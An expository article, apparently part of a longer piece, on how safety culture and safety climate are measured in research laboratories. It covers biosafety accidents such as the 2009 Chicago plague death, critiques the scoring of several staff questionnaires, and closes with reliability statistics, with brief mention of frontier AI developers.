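# Measuring Safety Culture in Research Laboratories, from High-Containment Biology to Frontier AI Developers

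## Safety culture, safety climate and laboratory accidents

Safety culture is the set of shared beliefs, expectations and habits that govern how an organisation treats danger, including when no rule applies or nobody is watching. The idea comes from nuclear power, and hospitals, airlines and laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have since adopted it. Assessors try to measure it with questionnaires, inspections, interviews and accident records. The question of how to measure it now also arises for the companies that train the most capable AI models, because those models could also do harm well outside the building.

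A death in Chicago in September 2009 shows why people study safety culture. A 60-year-old university researcher died of plague after working with a weakened strain of *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium. The strain had no record of infecting laboratory staff. *Fatal Laboratory-Acquired Infection with an Attenuated Yersinia pestis Strain*, a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes the agency's investigation with the university and local health departments. They found no major deficiency in the laboratory's engineering. Laboratory policy required gloves for handling the cultures, but coworkers told the investigators that the man wore them inconsistently. Attendance records showed that staff, including him, had missed a number of required biosafety courses.

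How the bacteria entered his body remains unknown. CDC thought only that they could have entered through the skin because his hands were bare. He also had an undiagnosed hereditary condition that overloads the body with iron, which may have supplied the iron the weakened strain lacked. It is therefore uncertain whether gloves would have saved him. Still, an auditor who read only the policies would have passed this laboratory on gloves and training. One man's failure to wear gloves might be a personal habit, but that is a less convincing explanation for several people missing required courses, and the evidence of those absences was in the university's own files.

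### From Chernobyl to biology

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident but did not settle on a meaning for some years. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make nuclear plant safety an "overriding priority" and ensure that each safety issue gets the attention it deserves. The panel thought good procedures were not enough "if merely practised mechanically". Because attitudes are intangible, assessors have to infer them from what they can observe. INSAG also expected managers to answer any description of a good culture with "But this is what we do already", so it attached a long set of questions for self-examination, meant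 to start an inquiry rather than serve as a yes/no checklist.

A reassessment of Chernobyl showed more clearly how safety culture differs from following rules. Soviet experts had told the panel in 1986 that the operators broke several rules. By the time of IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), INSAG had learned that some of those rules had never existed. For instance, no rule forbade running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of heat output, though one should have. The panel shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. It still held that safety culture was deficient, and extended that criticism to the designers and regulators. Engineers at another plant had discovered in 1983 that inserting the control rods could at first speed up the reaction, but the chief engineering organisation never imposed the restrictions it announced. INSAG concluded that Soviet regulations contained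 many sound requirements that nobody enforced.

Biologists adapted the nuclear model. The International Working Group on Strengthening the Culture of Biosafety (2020), which drew members from US agencies, the World Health Organization and biosafety associations, published a questionnaire that opens with a working definition. It defines culture as an assembly of beliefs, attitudes and patterns of behaviour that can "support, complement or enhance" procedures, rules and professional standards. Those standards cover theft and misuse of biological agents as well as accidental exposure and release, so the biological definition is broader than the nuclear one. It is also more neutral, since INSAG treated safety culture as something a plant could lack. For measurement, it is more useful to assume that every laboratory has a safety culture, good or bad, and to find out what it is like.

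### Culture and climate

Safety climate is what staff say at a given moment about how much safety matters where they work. It is the part of safety culture that a survey can measure. *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research* notes that the term is older than "safety culture" and that the psychologist Dov Zohar introduced it in 1980 to describe employees' shared perceptions of their workplace. According to *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, Zohar objected to managers who blamed workers for poor safety and wanted a survey that would turn attention to management. Many writers now use the two terms interchangeably. *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* counts more than 51 definitions of safety culture.

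Safety climate is worth distinguishing from safety culture because questionnaires generally capture only climate. In *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues (2006) surveyed 10,843 health workers in 203 hospital units and clinics. They deliberately called the result climate because, they reasoned, surveys capture perceptions and generally miss the behaviour, values and competence that also make up a culture. They treated one person's attitude as an opinion, and climate as the pooled attitudes of everyone in a unit. One respondent in five found it difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care, but the share ranged from none in some units to half in others.

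Even a longer or better-designed survey would miss part of a laboratory's safety culture, mainly because people cannot report what they no longer notice. Culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously", as the IAEA adviser Caroline Pike put it in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. A technician who has spent ten years in a laboratory where everyone reuses gloves may sincerely agree that colleagues follow good practice. Others notice the bad practice but keep quiet because they doubt that the survey is anonymous. Answers also reflect the week in which staff gave them, which may be the week after an accident.

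Similarly, the IAEA warned in later guidance that even comprehensive checks on equipment, documents and procedures might not reveal how strong a safety culture is, because so much of it is not directly visible. Researchers studying culture itself tend to use interviews and focus groups, and keep questionnaires for measuring climate. *From concept to practice* describes this division in dentistry.

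### Laboratories, pathogens and what goes wrong

The four biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4) describe a laboratory's building, its equipment and the working practices staff must follow. BSL-1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and BSL-2 is for common pathogens such as salmonella. BSL-3 laboratories handle pathogens that can cause serious disease, often through the air, and add controlled entry and an inward flow of air. BSL-4 is for the most lethal pathogens, many of which have no vaccine or treatment. Staff there wear full-body suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed into sealed cabinets. Canada uses a parallel scale of "containment levels", which appears in the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Canadian biosafety guideline*. If staff enter a BSL-3 room without protective clothing, the room no longer gives BSL-3 protection, even if its construction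 and ventilation meet the standard.

A risk group ranks the pathogen, from 1 to 4, by the danger it poses to people and communities. National authorities draw up their own lists, so the same microbe can be in different groups in different countries. For this reason, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, classed 12 of the 309 infections they collected as "RG2/3". Risk group and biosafety level usually correspond, but the level also depends on the strain and the task. A separate laboratory in the Chicago building worked with a fully virulent plague strain, which the US government regulates as a "select agent", a potential weapon or severe public health threat. The weakened strain was exempt, and the University of Chicago's *Rare infection may have caused death of Chicago scientist* explained that it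 did not require the same special precautions. That was reasonable on the evidence of the time, but it may also have made gloves seem optional.

An exposure incident is an event in which someone may have come into contact with a pathogen or toxin, such as a contaminated needle piercing a glove, whether or not they fell ill. Few exposure incidents end in disease. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *2024 Annual Surveillance Report on Exposure Incidents* lists 71 confirmed incidents involving 132 people, with one confirmed infection and two suspected. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as dropping a flask that stays whole. INSAG cited the reporting of errors without apparent consequences as an example of a habit that reveals staff attitudes. A laboratory with more reports is therefore not necessarily more dangerous, since its staff may simply be more willing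 to report.

A laboratory-acquired infection is one that a person caught, or can reasonably be assumed to have caught, through laboratory work. The source often has to be assumed, as in Chicago, where neither family nor coworkers knew of a needle prick or a splash. Investigators tied the death to the laboratory because the bacteria had the same missing stretch of DNA as the weakened strain and carried an antibiotic-resistance gene that researchers commonly insert as a marker. Neither the clinic that first saw the man nor the hospital had recorded his occupation, and an emergency physician learned where he worked only three days after he died.

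An escape is the unintended movement of a pathogen out of its containment. Blacksell and colleagues call it internal if the pathogen gets out of a safety cabinet but stays inside the laboratory, and external if it gets past the outer barrier. External escapes can happen through contaminated wastewater, leaking parcels, or an infected worker who unknowingly passes the disease on to neighbours.

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have tended to set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives two examples: the European Union's AI Act applies its "systemic risk" category above 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a Biden-era US order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Developers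 test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone acquire weapons or mount cyberattacks, and publish safety frameworks that set out the risks they test for and what they will do if they find them. Britain's AI Security Institute has stated that these tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Safety therefore depends a good deal on how staff treat a doubtful result when a release date is close, which no framework can specify in full.

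### Errors, violations and two kinds of failure

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides human failure into errors, which are unintentional, and violations, in which someone knowingly breaks a rule. A technician who picks up the wrong one of two similar bottles has made a type of error HSE calls a slip. Forgetting a step is a lapse, and doing the wrong thing while believing it is right is a mistake. The Chicago researcher's failure to wear gloves looks like a violation, because the laboratory required them and he sometimes wore them. But his case also fits rather well with HSE's caution that investigators often label as violations what are really mistakes by people who never had proper training.

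Violations are rarely malicious. HSE attributes most of them to a wish to get the job done, often with badly designed equipment or unworkable rules. Training does little to prevent slips, which experienced people make on familiar tasks, but better design helps. To address violations, the employer has to find out why people commit them. The Australian offshore regulator NOPSEMA, in *Human factors*, singles out the routine violation, which is commonplace and which most members of a workplace commit. Routine violations matter most to an assessor of culture because newcomers learn them from colleagues as the normal way to work.

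Errors and violations are things individuals do, whereas calling a failure procedural or cultural is a judgement about where in the organisation it came from. Investigators trace a procedural failure to a written procedure that was missing, wrong or misapplied. When the dangerous H5N1 bird flu virus contaminated samples of the milder H9N2 at a CDC laboratory in 2014, the laboratory had no specific written procedure for the work, according to CIDRAP's *CDC probe of H5N1 cross-contamination reveals protocol lapses, reporting delays*. Investigators trace a cultural failure to what the organisation tolerated, rewarded or discouraged. The missed courses in Chicago are an example, because the requirement was clear and the university let people miss them.

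It is not always easy to separate safety culture from other causes of an accident. The scientist in the H5N1 case also reported rushing to a meeting during a period of heavy workload. The missing document explains most of what happened if that was one bad day, but less if people there always worked that way. Accident statistics can hide this difference. Blacksell and colleagues count inadequate training, the wrong protective equipment and the sniffing of culture dishes all as "procedural errors". Someone may sniff a dish because they don't know it is dangerous, or because everyone in their laboratory does it.

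An event can also be both a procedural and a cultural failure. Suppose a procedure tells staff to change their outer clothing in an anteroom that is too cramped to change in. Staff begin to skip the step, and for a year their supervisor neither enforces it nor has it rewritten. The faulty procedure is a procedural failure, and the supervisor's year of inaction is a cultural one. Rewriting the procedure would make it possible to follow, but staff would still have learned that rules are negotiable. Disciplining them without rewriting it would leave them with a rule they cannot follow.

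In late 2014, two monkeys in outdoor breeding cages at Tulane University's primate centre in Louisiana fell ill with *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, a soil bacterium that can kill people. The strain came from the centre's BSL-3 laboratory. CDC's *Conclusion of Select Agent Inquiry into Burkholderia pseudomallei Release* (2015) reported that staff "frequently entered" the laboratory without appropriate protective clothing. CDC also required the centre to review and revise its clothing procedures before restarting the research, so it evidently thought that following the existing ones more closely would not be enough. The route of escape is disputed, but both proposed explanations involve something staff did repeatedly. Healthbeat's *Monkey escape is latest safety breach involving Tulane research facility* (2025) recounts that investigators from the US Department of Agriculture thought wastewater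 a more likely route than clothing. They described staff draining the blood of infected monkeys straight into a sink, with no time for disinfectant to work.

INSAG had found the same mixture at Chernobyl. The operators left the emergency cooling system switched off for much longer than their test required, with the chief engineer's approval and within the regulations. The panel still took this as a sign of poor safety culture, because both the procedures and the operators' conduct showed little concern about disabling protection.

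No single instrument could have picked all this up. The International Working Group advises laboratories to combine its survey with records, observation of work, focus groups and interviews. With the testing of scores and the study of accidents added, an assessment has six tasks, in this order:

1. Ask staff, by questionnaire, how much safety counts where they work.
2. Test the scores. Check that the questions measure something consistently, that members of a team agree closely enough for a team average to mean anything, and that scores bear some relation to accidents.
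3. Look and interview: watch the work, read the documents, and talk to people at every level, including those who clean the rooms and handle the waste.
4. Count exposure incidents, infections, escapes and near misses, with an allowance for those that nobody reported.
5. Study accident investigations, the organisation's own and those of places like it, for what people had come to tolerate beforehand.
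6. Combine the results, and look hardest at the points where they disagree. A high survey score beside an empty incident log, for example, could come from a careful laboratory or from one where people have stopped reporting.

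## Surveying laboratory staff: the questionnaires and how they are scored

Serious accidents are rare in research laboratories, and even a badly run laboratory can go years without one, so a safety officer can learn little from yearly injury counts. *A multi-site pilot test study to measure safety climate* gives this as a reason to survey staff at universities, where people work with many kinds of hazard but detectable harm seldom follows. Researchers tried out a questionnaire on 971 people at five US universities, and the average score was 3.92 out of 5. Whether that score is reassuring depends on how the researchers turned answers into numbers and on who answered.

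### Eighty statements about biosafety

The questionnaire that the International Working Group issued in January 2020 covers any organisation that handles biological agents. It is a working draft, and the group invited comments on it. Members wrote some of the questions themselves and adapted others from earlier material, including IAEA guidance on nuclear security. Respondents first mark their job category and then react to 80 statements, 20 in each of four parts that the group calls elements:

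- *Management Systems* covers whether policies and procedures exist and whether staff know about them. Examples are emergency drills, training, waste handling and the list of people allowed access to pathogens.
- *Behavior of Leadership and Personnel* covers what managers and colleagues do. One statement is "Everyone in my facility properly disposes of contaminated materials."
- *Principles for Guiding Decisions and Behaviors* covers codes of conduct, personal responsibility and how the organisation reacts to mistakes.
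- *Beliefs, Opinions, and Attitudes* runs from the adequacy of protective equipment to the threat of bioterrorism.

Some of the statements are more useful than others. "My organization cares more about biosafety than about the results of our work" is a good climate question, because no document could settle it and staff are the people who would know. An assessor can check many of the *Management Systems* statements against the files, but it is still worth putting them to staff. If the safety office has a procedure and half the laboratory thinks there is none, the assessor can discover this only by comparing the files with the survey.

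Eleven of the 20 statements under *Beliefs, Opinions, and Attitudes* concern science in general, or the respondent's own convictions and intentions, and have little to do with the laboratory. A technician can sincerely agree that "Scientists have an obligation to do no harm" while working in a laboratory where nobody wears gloves. Most people who work in a laboratory will agree with these statements, so this element is likely to score well almost anywhere.

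The wording also favours high scores. Agreement is meant to be the good answer to all 80 statements, so someone who ticks "agree" down the page without reading gets 80%. One statement contains a stray negative ("I don't/wouldn't/won't not perform research without proper risk mitigation measures"), so anyone who reads it literally would have to disagree. No statement mentions deadlines or workload, which is a serious gap because the scientist in CDC's H5N1 case was hurrying to a meeting.

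### From answers to percentages and colours

"Strongly disagree" earns 1 point, "disagree" 2, "neither agree nor disagree" 3, "agree" 4 and "strongly agree" 5. A further box, "N/A or I don't know", earns 0. For each element the assessor adds up the respondent's 20 answers and divides by the maximum of 100:

element score = (sum of the 20 answers ÷ 100) × 100%

The assessor then averages the percentages over all respondents, or over each job category, and colour-codes the result. Scores up to 40% are red, meaning corrective action is needed as soon as possible. Scores from 41% to 60% are yellow, meaning there is a concern. Scores of 61% or more are green, or "adequate to excellent".

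The International Working Group illustrates the scoring with a completed form for *Management Systems*, presumably an invented one. The answers add up to 57 points, or 57%, which gives a yellow rating. The respondent ticked "N/A or I don't know" twice, once about whether safety information is readily available and once about a procedure for reporting a coworker's unusual behaviour. Both answers count as zero, which is lower than the score for "strongly disagree". Excluding them gives 57 points out of a possible 90, or 63%, which turns the rating green and changes the advice to the laboratory from "concern" to "adequate or excellent", although the respondent's opinions are the same.

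Counting "I don't know" as a bad answer makes some sense, because a technician who doesn't know how to report a colleague's odd behaviour can't use the procedure, even if it is in the manual. But the same box also serves for "not applicable". Suppose a secretary agrees with 14 of the 20 statements and ticks that box for the six about bench work. She scores 56%, while a technician who agrees with all 20 scores 80%. A chart by job category would then show a 24-point gap, although neither person had any criticism. Assessors can avoid this by printing a box for each answer, leaving both out of the average, and reporting the share of "I don't know" answers separately.

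The boundary between yellow and green is also oddly placed. A respondent who answers "neither agree nor disagree" (3) to all 20 statements scores 60%, which is yellow. If she changes one answer to "agree" (4), she scores 61%, which is green. The group also tells assessors to colour individual statements, with 0 and 1 red, 2 and 3 yellow, and 4 and 5 green, but these colours don't match those for the elements. An element can be green when 19 of its 20 statements are yellow, and it can be red when all 20 answers are "disagree" (2), which is yellow for a single statement.

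The group gives no reason for its boundaries. The five-university study's score of 3.92 is 78% by the group's method. If American universities typically score near that, most of them would be well within the green band. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that only very unhappy laboratories would fall outside green.

Dividing by five is part of the problem, because it gives 20% to a respondent who strongly disagrees with everything. It would be better to subtract 1 from each answer and divide by 4, so that "strongly disagree" becomes 0%, neutral 50% and "agree" 75%. The example then scores 39 out of 72, or 54%. An assessor who wants green to mean that people generally agree could set the boundary at 75%.

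When the University of Maryland (2021) surveyed its own laboratories, it calculated the percentage of people who chose either of the two favourable answers to each question, rather than an average. One person's answers can be counted in the same way. In the working group's example, the respondent agreed with eight statements, disagreed with seven, was neutral on three and gave no opinion on two. These counts describe someone with serious reservations much better than a score of 57% or 63%.

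The individual answers matter even more. The respondent disagreed that the laboratory had procedures for decontamination and waste management, which lowers the total by only two points compared with "agree". If a real member of staff gave that answer, the assessor should find out why the same day, because US Department of Agriculture investigators suspected untreated waste in the Tulane case.

Some statements also nearly repeat others. Statements 9 and 13 both concern an up-to-date list of people with access to biological agents, and the respondent agreed with one and disagreed with the other. Statements 11 and 16 both concern reporting a coworker's unusual behaviour, and she answered "disagree" to one and "I don't know" to the other. Survey designers sometimes repeat a question on purpose to catch careless answers, but the group does not tell assessors to compare the pairs, so the repetition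 only gives those topics double weight. If a real respondent contradicted herself in this way, her other answers would be in doubt too.

The group calls the colours a starting point for further analysis. It recommends using trained assessors, with help from psychologists and sociologists, and leaves space for comments after each element, but a busy manager may read only the colour.

### Which staff answer

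The International Working Group suggests comparing the scores of laboratory workers, supervisors and managers. This is probably the most useful way to use the results, because differences between groups in the same building do not depend on where the colour boundaries are set. The form needs a small change first, because it has a single box for middle and top managers, whereas the Working Group's sample charts show them separately.

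The University of Maryland based its analysis on such a comparison. For every question that both groups answered, it calculated the percentage of favourable answers among principal investigators, the scientists who run laboratories, and among the researchers who work for them. It used the difference to measure how far their perceptions diverged. Comparing answers to each question matters because the two groups could have the same average and still disagree about, say, whether anyone checks the protective equipment.

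Supervisors tend to rate their laboratory as safer than their staff do. *Safety climate in university laboratories. Part II* compared a survey of European universities with a study published in 2013 and found that people in supervisory positions rated laboratory safety and management's commitment more highly. It concluded that surveys aimed at supervisors are not representative. The gap does not show who is right, so an assessor has to inspect the laboratory. Supervisors may know of precautions that a student never notices, or they may have stopped working at the bench and be describing the laboratory as they remember it.

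Staff can also rate their laboratories too generously. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* described an international survey of about 2,400 scientists, published around 2013. About 86% thought that their laboratories were safe places to work, though just under half had been injured. Both figures can be accurate, since the injuries ranged from animal bites to inhaling chemicals, and a bite can happen in a well-run laboratory. But many respondents also mentioned unreported injuries, frequent lone working and a lack of training on specific hazards. People seem to answer general questions such as "Is your laboratory safe?" favourably even when they can list quite a few problems if prompted.

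Comparing groups makes answers less anonymous. The working group's form records each person's job category beside their answers, which identifies the supervisor in a team that has only one. A promise not to report results for groups below a certain size, such as ten people, would help, but only if staff hear about it before they answer.

### Building a scale from the answers

The International Working Group fixed its four elements in advance, on the model of nuclear safety and security culture. Researchers can also derive the groups of questions from the answers, using factor analysis. If people who agree with one statement usually agree with certain others, the analysis treats those statements as signs of a single underlying factor, such as trust in management. Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to find the number of factors and the questions that belong to each, and they usually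 drop questions that fit nowhere. They then use confirmatory factor analysis to test whether a structure specified beforehand fits the data, ideally with answers from different people. The working group's draft includes no such test, so readers cannot tell from it whether the four elements are distinct or whether, given their overlap, there might well be only two.

Mareedu's (2021) doctoral dissertation at the University of Louisville, *Development and validation of biosafety climate scale*, used both kinds of analysis to build a scale for biological laboratories. It drew on surveys, interviews and programme evaluations at public universities across the United States, including a national survey of researchers and of biosafety professionals, who advise laboratories on the rules and check that they follow them. It aimed to understand the gaps between the two groups. Comparing them is a good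 choice because the biosafety office usually writes and interprets the survey, and its staff may not notice when the people answering understand a question differently.

Mareedu also examined how the COVID-19 pandemic and the management of a university's biosafety programme affected researchers' perceptions. A rise in scores after a pandemic, or after a well-publicised accident elsewhere, may have little to do with anything the laboratory did.

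Researchers' views of what biosafety is for also affect their answers. The University of Kent's *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on national surveys, interviews and workshops in the United States, describes a gap between policy and practice in which people frequently treat biosafety as a burdensome requirement rather than a way of managing risk. Researchers who feel that way would readily agree that their organisation has procedures, since they find those procedures burdensome. A laboratory can therefore score high on *Management Systems* even if its staff regard safety as paperwork.

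Jung and Meyer (2023), at EPFL, the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne, surveyed 993 people from different universities for *Safety climate in university laboratories. Part I* and arrived at a model with three factors. They calculated a relative weight for each variable so that the answers combine into a single safety climate figure. They use this figure in the laboratory's risk assessment through control banding, a method that sorts risks into a few broad bands when exact measurement is impractical. In principle, two laboratories doing the same experiment could have to take different precautions because one has a worse safety climate.

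This gives a survey consequences, which most surveys lack, but it also has drawbacks. A single figure can hide one very weak factor behind two strong ones, so the assessor should keep the three scores as well. Weights estimated from university staff in general may not suit a BSL-3 suite, where everyone has had long training and people may differ in other ways. Once staff learn that a low score brings extra precautions, they also have a reason to give more favorable answers. Jung and Meyer maintain that climate is a blend of individual and group values, which raises the statistical question of whether team members agree closely enough to have a group value at all.

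### Asking staff where the hazards are

A survey can also draw on what staff know about the dangers of their own work. Keckler, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Development and implementation of evidence-based laboratory safety management tools*, describe a yearly cycle they set up in a BSL-2 laboratory at CDC. Staff fill in a survey, a team of specialists looks for weak points, the laboratory tries remedies, and the next survey shows whether the answers have changed. In 2016, 34 of 36 staff responded, and in 2017, 49 of 54. These rates are very high for a voluntary online survey, perhaps because it took only 16 minutes.

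Most of the survey is about equipment and tasks. For 25 types of equipment and 14 activities, staff estimated how often they used or did it, how likely an error was, and how likely an error was to injure or expose someone. The researchers averaged each estimate over all respondents and multiplied the averages:

relative risk = severity × probability × exposure

The score is severity × probability × exposure. Severity and probability run from 1 to 5, and exposure from 1 (yearly) to 4 (daily), so the maximum is 100. A score of 80 or more is critical and a score below 20 is low. A daily task in which errors are unlikely, and unlikely to hurt anyone, would get 2 × 2 × 4 = 16, which is low.

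The researchers' "severity" score measures how likely an error is to cause harm, regardless of how serious the harm would be. A needle that might transmit a treatable bacterium could get the same score as one that might transmit an incurable virus. This simplification is tolerable in a BSL-2 laboratory, but anyone using the method in a BSL-4 laboratory should also estimate how bad the outcome would be.

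The instructions also exclude some dangerous work. Staff answered the equipment and activity questions about the riskiest group of microbes they handled at least once a week. In 2016, twelve people worked with high-risk organisms but only three did so weekly, so the other nine answered about safer work. Yet staff may be least practised at the dangerous tasks they do only every two months.

The rankings were only partly stable. Staff rated freezers and water baths the riskiest equipment in 2016, and machinery and compressed gas the riskiest in 2017. Only needles and electrical hazards were in the top five both years. The list of riskiest activities changed less, and spills, repetitive motion, explosion and aerosols appeared on it both years. The laboratory had grown by half between the surveys, so it is hard to know whether people's opinions changed or the mix of staff did.

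Three questions dealt directly with safety culture, and they show how much the answer options matter. CDC's *CEMB Lab Risk Survey*, which staff filled in, lists twelve problems, such as "Intentional risky behavior" and rushed work, and offers the answers "yearly", "monthly", "weekly" and "daily", but not "never". A technician who had never seen a colleague take a deliberate risk had to tick "yearly" or leave the row blank. The median answer was "monthly" for rushed staff and disorganised work spaces and "yearly" for the rest. A median of "yearly" could mean that a problem happened now and then or hardly at all.

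In another question, staff rated the priority that 13 groups, from lab mates up to the director's office, gave to safety. They could choose "top priority", "low priority", "not considered" or "Who is this group?". There was no option for moderate priority, so the median of "top priority" at every level of management is less impressive than it looks. Including "Who is this group?" was a good idea, though, because it separates staff who don't know a group from those who have a low opinion of it.

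The question about reporting is the best of the three, because people find it easier to be frank about their colleagues than about themselves, and an assessor can later check reporting against the incident log. Staff estimated how likely any of their colleagues were to report a safety lapse, for seven outcomes from a probable human exposure to a near miss. The median answer was that staff would "absolutely" report an exposure, a release or a major injury. For a near miss, it was "It could go either way", defined on the form as a 30% to 69% chance.

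The laboratory responded in 2016 with a new system for reporting incidents. A year later the median answer for near misses was the same, but for minor injuries it had fallen from "absolutely" to "most likely". Keckler and colleagues suspect that the new requirements made reporting more of a burden. They call the fall statistically significant, but they print a p-value above 0.05, which would not be significant by their own criterion. They acknowledge that the survey cannot prove what caused a change. Even so, a manager who introduces a reporting system should want to know about such a result, which the incident log alone would not have shown.

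Other answers improved. The share of staff who said they used eye protection rose from 31% to 97%, most likely because CDC had begun to require safety glasses in all its laboratories. Reported use of safety cabinets and similar engineering controls rose from 83% to 100% after refresher training on the cabinets. Staff may have changed their behavior, or they may have learned what they ought to answer. In 2017 all of them said they used procedures and training themselves, but their median estimate was that staff followed the laboratory's protocols only "mostly", meaning 60% to 99% of the time. Keckler and colleagues took this as a sign that people rated themselves too favorably.

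The researchers collected age, experience and management level in a separate questionnaire, so that nobody could connect these details with a person's answers. This protected the anonymity of 36 people who all knew one another, but it also prevented the researchers from comparing supervisors with everyone else, the comparison that Maryland thought most important. In a laboratory of that size it may be impossible to have both anonymity and this comparison, and frank answers probably matter more.

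### General questionnaires

The Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50) dates from 2010 and applies to any kind of workplace. Its 50 items cover seven dimensions, listed in *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (Min, Jang and colleagues, 2024). Three concern management: the priority it gives to safety, whether it involves workers in decisions, and whether it treats them justly. Two concern workers' commitment to safety and their refusal to accept risks. Of the remaining two, one covers communication, learning and trust in coworkers' competence, and the other covers trust in the workplace's safety systems.

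Min and colleagues surveyed 5,512 Korean workers with a five-item version of the questionnaire, which covers only two of the seven dimensions. Three items are about management and two about workers. The answers run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no neutral option, so respondents cannot get a good score by having no opinion. One item is reverse-scored, so agreeing that minor accidents are a normal part of daily work counts against the workplace. Two or more unfavourable answers put a workplace in the "unfavorable" category, and 34% of respondents fell into it.

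One of the five items covers whether management encourages people to follow safety rules even when the schedule is tight. The working group's 80 statements omit this subject, and a laboratory could easily add it. A general questionnaire, however, doesn't cover containment, the theft of pathogens, or research that someone could misuse, so a laboratory with high scores on all seven Nordic dimensions might still have staff who don't know what to do when the airflow fails.

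General questionnaires also differ somewhat in how they define safety climate. *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure* presents a questionnaire with seven parts, like the Nordic one, and both cover leadership, communication and coworkers. The cross-industry measure adds training, equipment and housekeeping, and rewards for safe work, while only the Nordic one covers fair treatment. Assessors should therefore not compare overall scores from different questionnaires, even if both are out of 5.

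The main advantage of NOSACQ-50 is that researchers have tried it widely. Min and colleagues report that versions in more than 45 languages have passed validation, though the Korean version they used had not. Validation matters for laboratories with international staff because a translation is in effect a new questionnaire until someone has tested it.

### High-containment laboratories

There is little survey evidence from BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. Keckler and colleagues did their study in a BSL-2 laboratory. The Louisville and EPFL studies recruited from universities generally, and the Korean survey recruited from the general workforce. The International Working Group intended its questionnaire for all kinds of organisations, including high-containment laboratories, but published it without results.

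Most published results from high-containment laboratories are based on checklists that the facility or its director completes. *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories* collected self-assessments from 32 European facilities in 18 countries in 2016 and 2017. The facilities were 25 BSL-3 laboratories, five BSL-4 laboratories where staff wear suits, and two BSL-4 lines of sealed cabinets. The checklist had 14 elements, and the number of facilities that fully met an element ranged from 11, for both emergency plans and containment perimeters, to 29. The facilities were evidently willing to admit gaps, but no outsider checked their answers, and the researchers withheld results that touched on security.

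India's 2026 scheme for its network of BSL-3 laboratories, set out in *A framework for evaluating biosafety and biosecurity*, scores staff on their qualifications, health records and training in protective equipment and spills. The scheme would have picked up the missed courses in Chicago but not the work done without gloves. *State of the art in biosafety at the European National Reference Laboratories*, also from 2026, covers laboratories that test for prion diseases, such as mad cow disease. It put 25 questions, 21 of them yes/no, to the directors of 31 laboratories. Supervisors tend to give more favourable accounts than their staff, so it would have been useful to ask the technicians too.

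*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports a 2024 survey sent to 1,096 biosafety professionals in the United States, 541 of whom answered at least part of it. The survey covered their knowledge and opinions of policy on research that could be misused and on pathogens made more dangerous in the laboratory. Respondents oversee some of the riskiest experiments, so their views on these policies are useful, but the survey does not measure safety climate among the staff who do the experiments.

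Published climate surveys of BSL-3 and BSL-4 staff seem to be nonexistent or very rare. Some facilities may run such surveys but keep the results private, probably for security reasons and because the teams are so small that even an average could reveal individual answers. A published average for eight people, for example, is hardly anonymous.

An assessor in such a laboratory therefore has no outside score to compare with, and the 3.92 from American universities would be a poor substitute. The better comparisons are with the laboratory's own score a year earlier, or between its supervisors and technicians if there are enough of each. A sensible first survey would combine a tested general questionnaire, CDC's question about which lapses colleagues would report, and a dozen or so of the working group's statements about the respondent's own laboratory.

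| Instrument | Items | Population | Validation | Use in high containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment framework, International Working Group | 80 statements in four elements | Any organisation handling biological agents | None in the 2020 draft | Intended for it, but no published results known |
| Biosafety climate scale, Mareedu | Statements on biosafety climate, grouped by factor analysis | Researchers and biosafety professionals at US public universities | Exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis | Not specific to it |
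| Laboratory risk survey, Keckler and colleagues | 33 questions in 2016, 31 in 2017; three on safety culture | One CDC laboratory; 34 and 49 respondents | Review by six specialists; consistency figures for five scales, none for the safety culture questions | No (BSL-2) |
| University laboratory model, Jung and Meyer | Three weighted factors, combined into one figure | 993 respondents from different universities | Exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis | Not specific to it |
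| NOSACQ-50, as described by Min and colleagues | 50 items in seven dimensions; a short version has five | Workers in any industry | Validated in more than 45 languages, not yet in Korean | No published results known |
| European checklist, *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories* | 14 management elements | 32 facilities, which assessed themselves | No outside check of the answers | Yes (BSL-3 and BSL-4), but does not measure staff climate |

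## Testing a survey score: reliability, agreement and the link to accidents

An average score of 3.9 out of 5 is worth acting on only if the survey statements it combines measure the same thing and the respondents broadly agree. Both conditions have standard statistical checks, most of which an assessor can do in a spreadsheet. These checks show whether a score is consistent, but not whether low scores go with more accidents, which is still largely unknown for biological laboratories.

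### Reliability

Cronbach's alpha measures how far people's answers to the statements on a scale rise and fall together. If staff who agree that managers listen to them also tend to agree that managers pay for repairs, the two statements seem to reflect one opinion, and it makes sense to add them up. For a scale of k statements:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances ÷ variance of the total score)

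Variance is a measure of spread, roughly the average squared distance from the mean. If answers to the statements are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances and alpha is 0. If the answers tend to rise and fall together, the total varies more and alpha gets closer to 1. Many researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum acceptable alpha.

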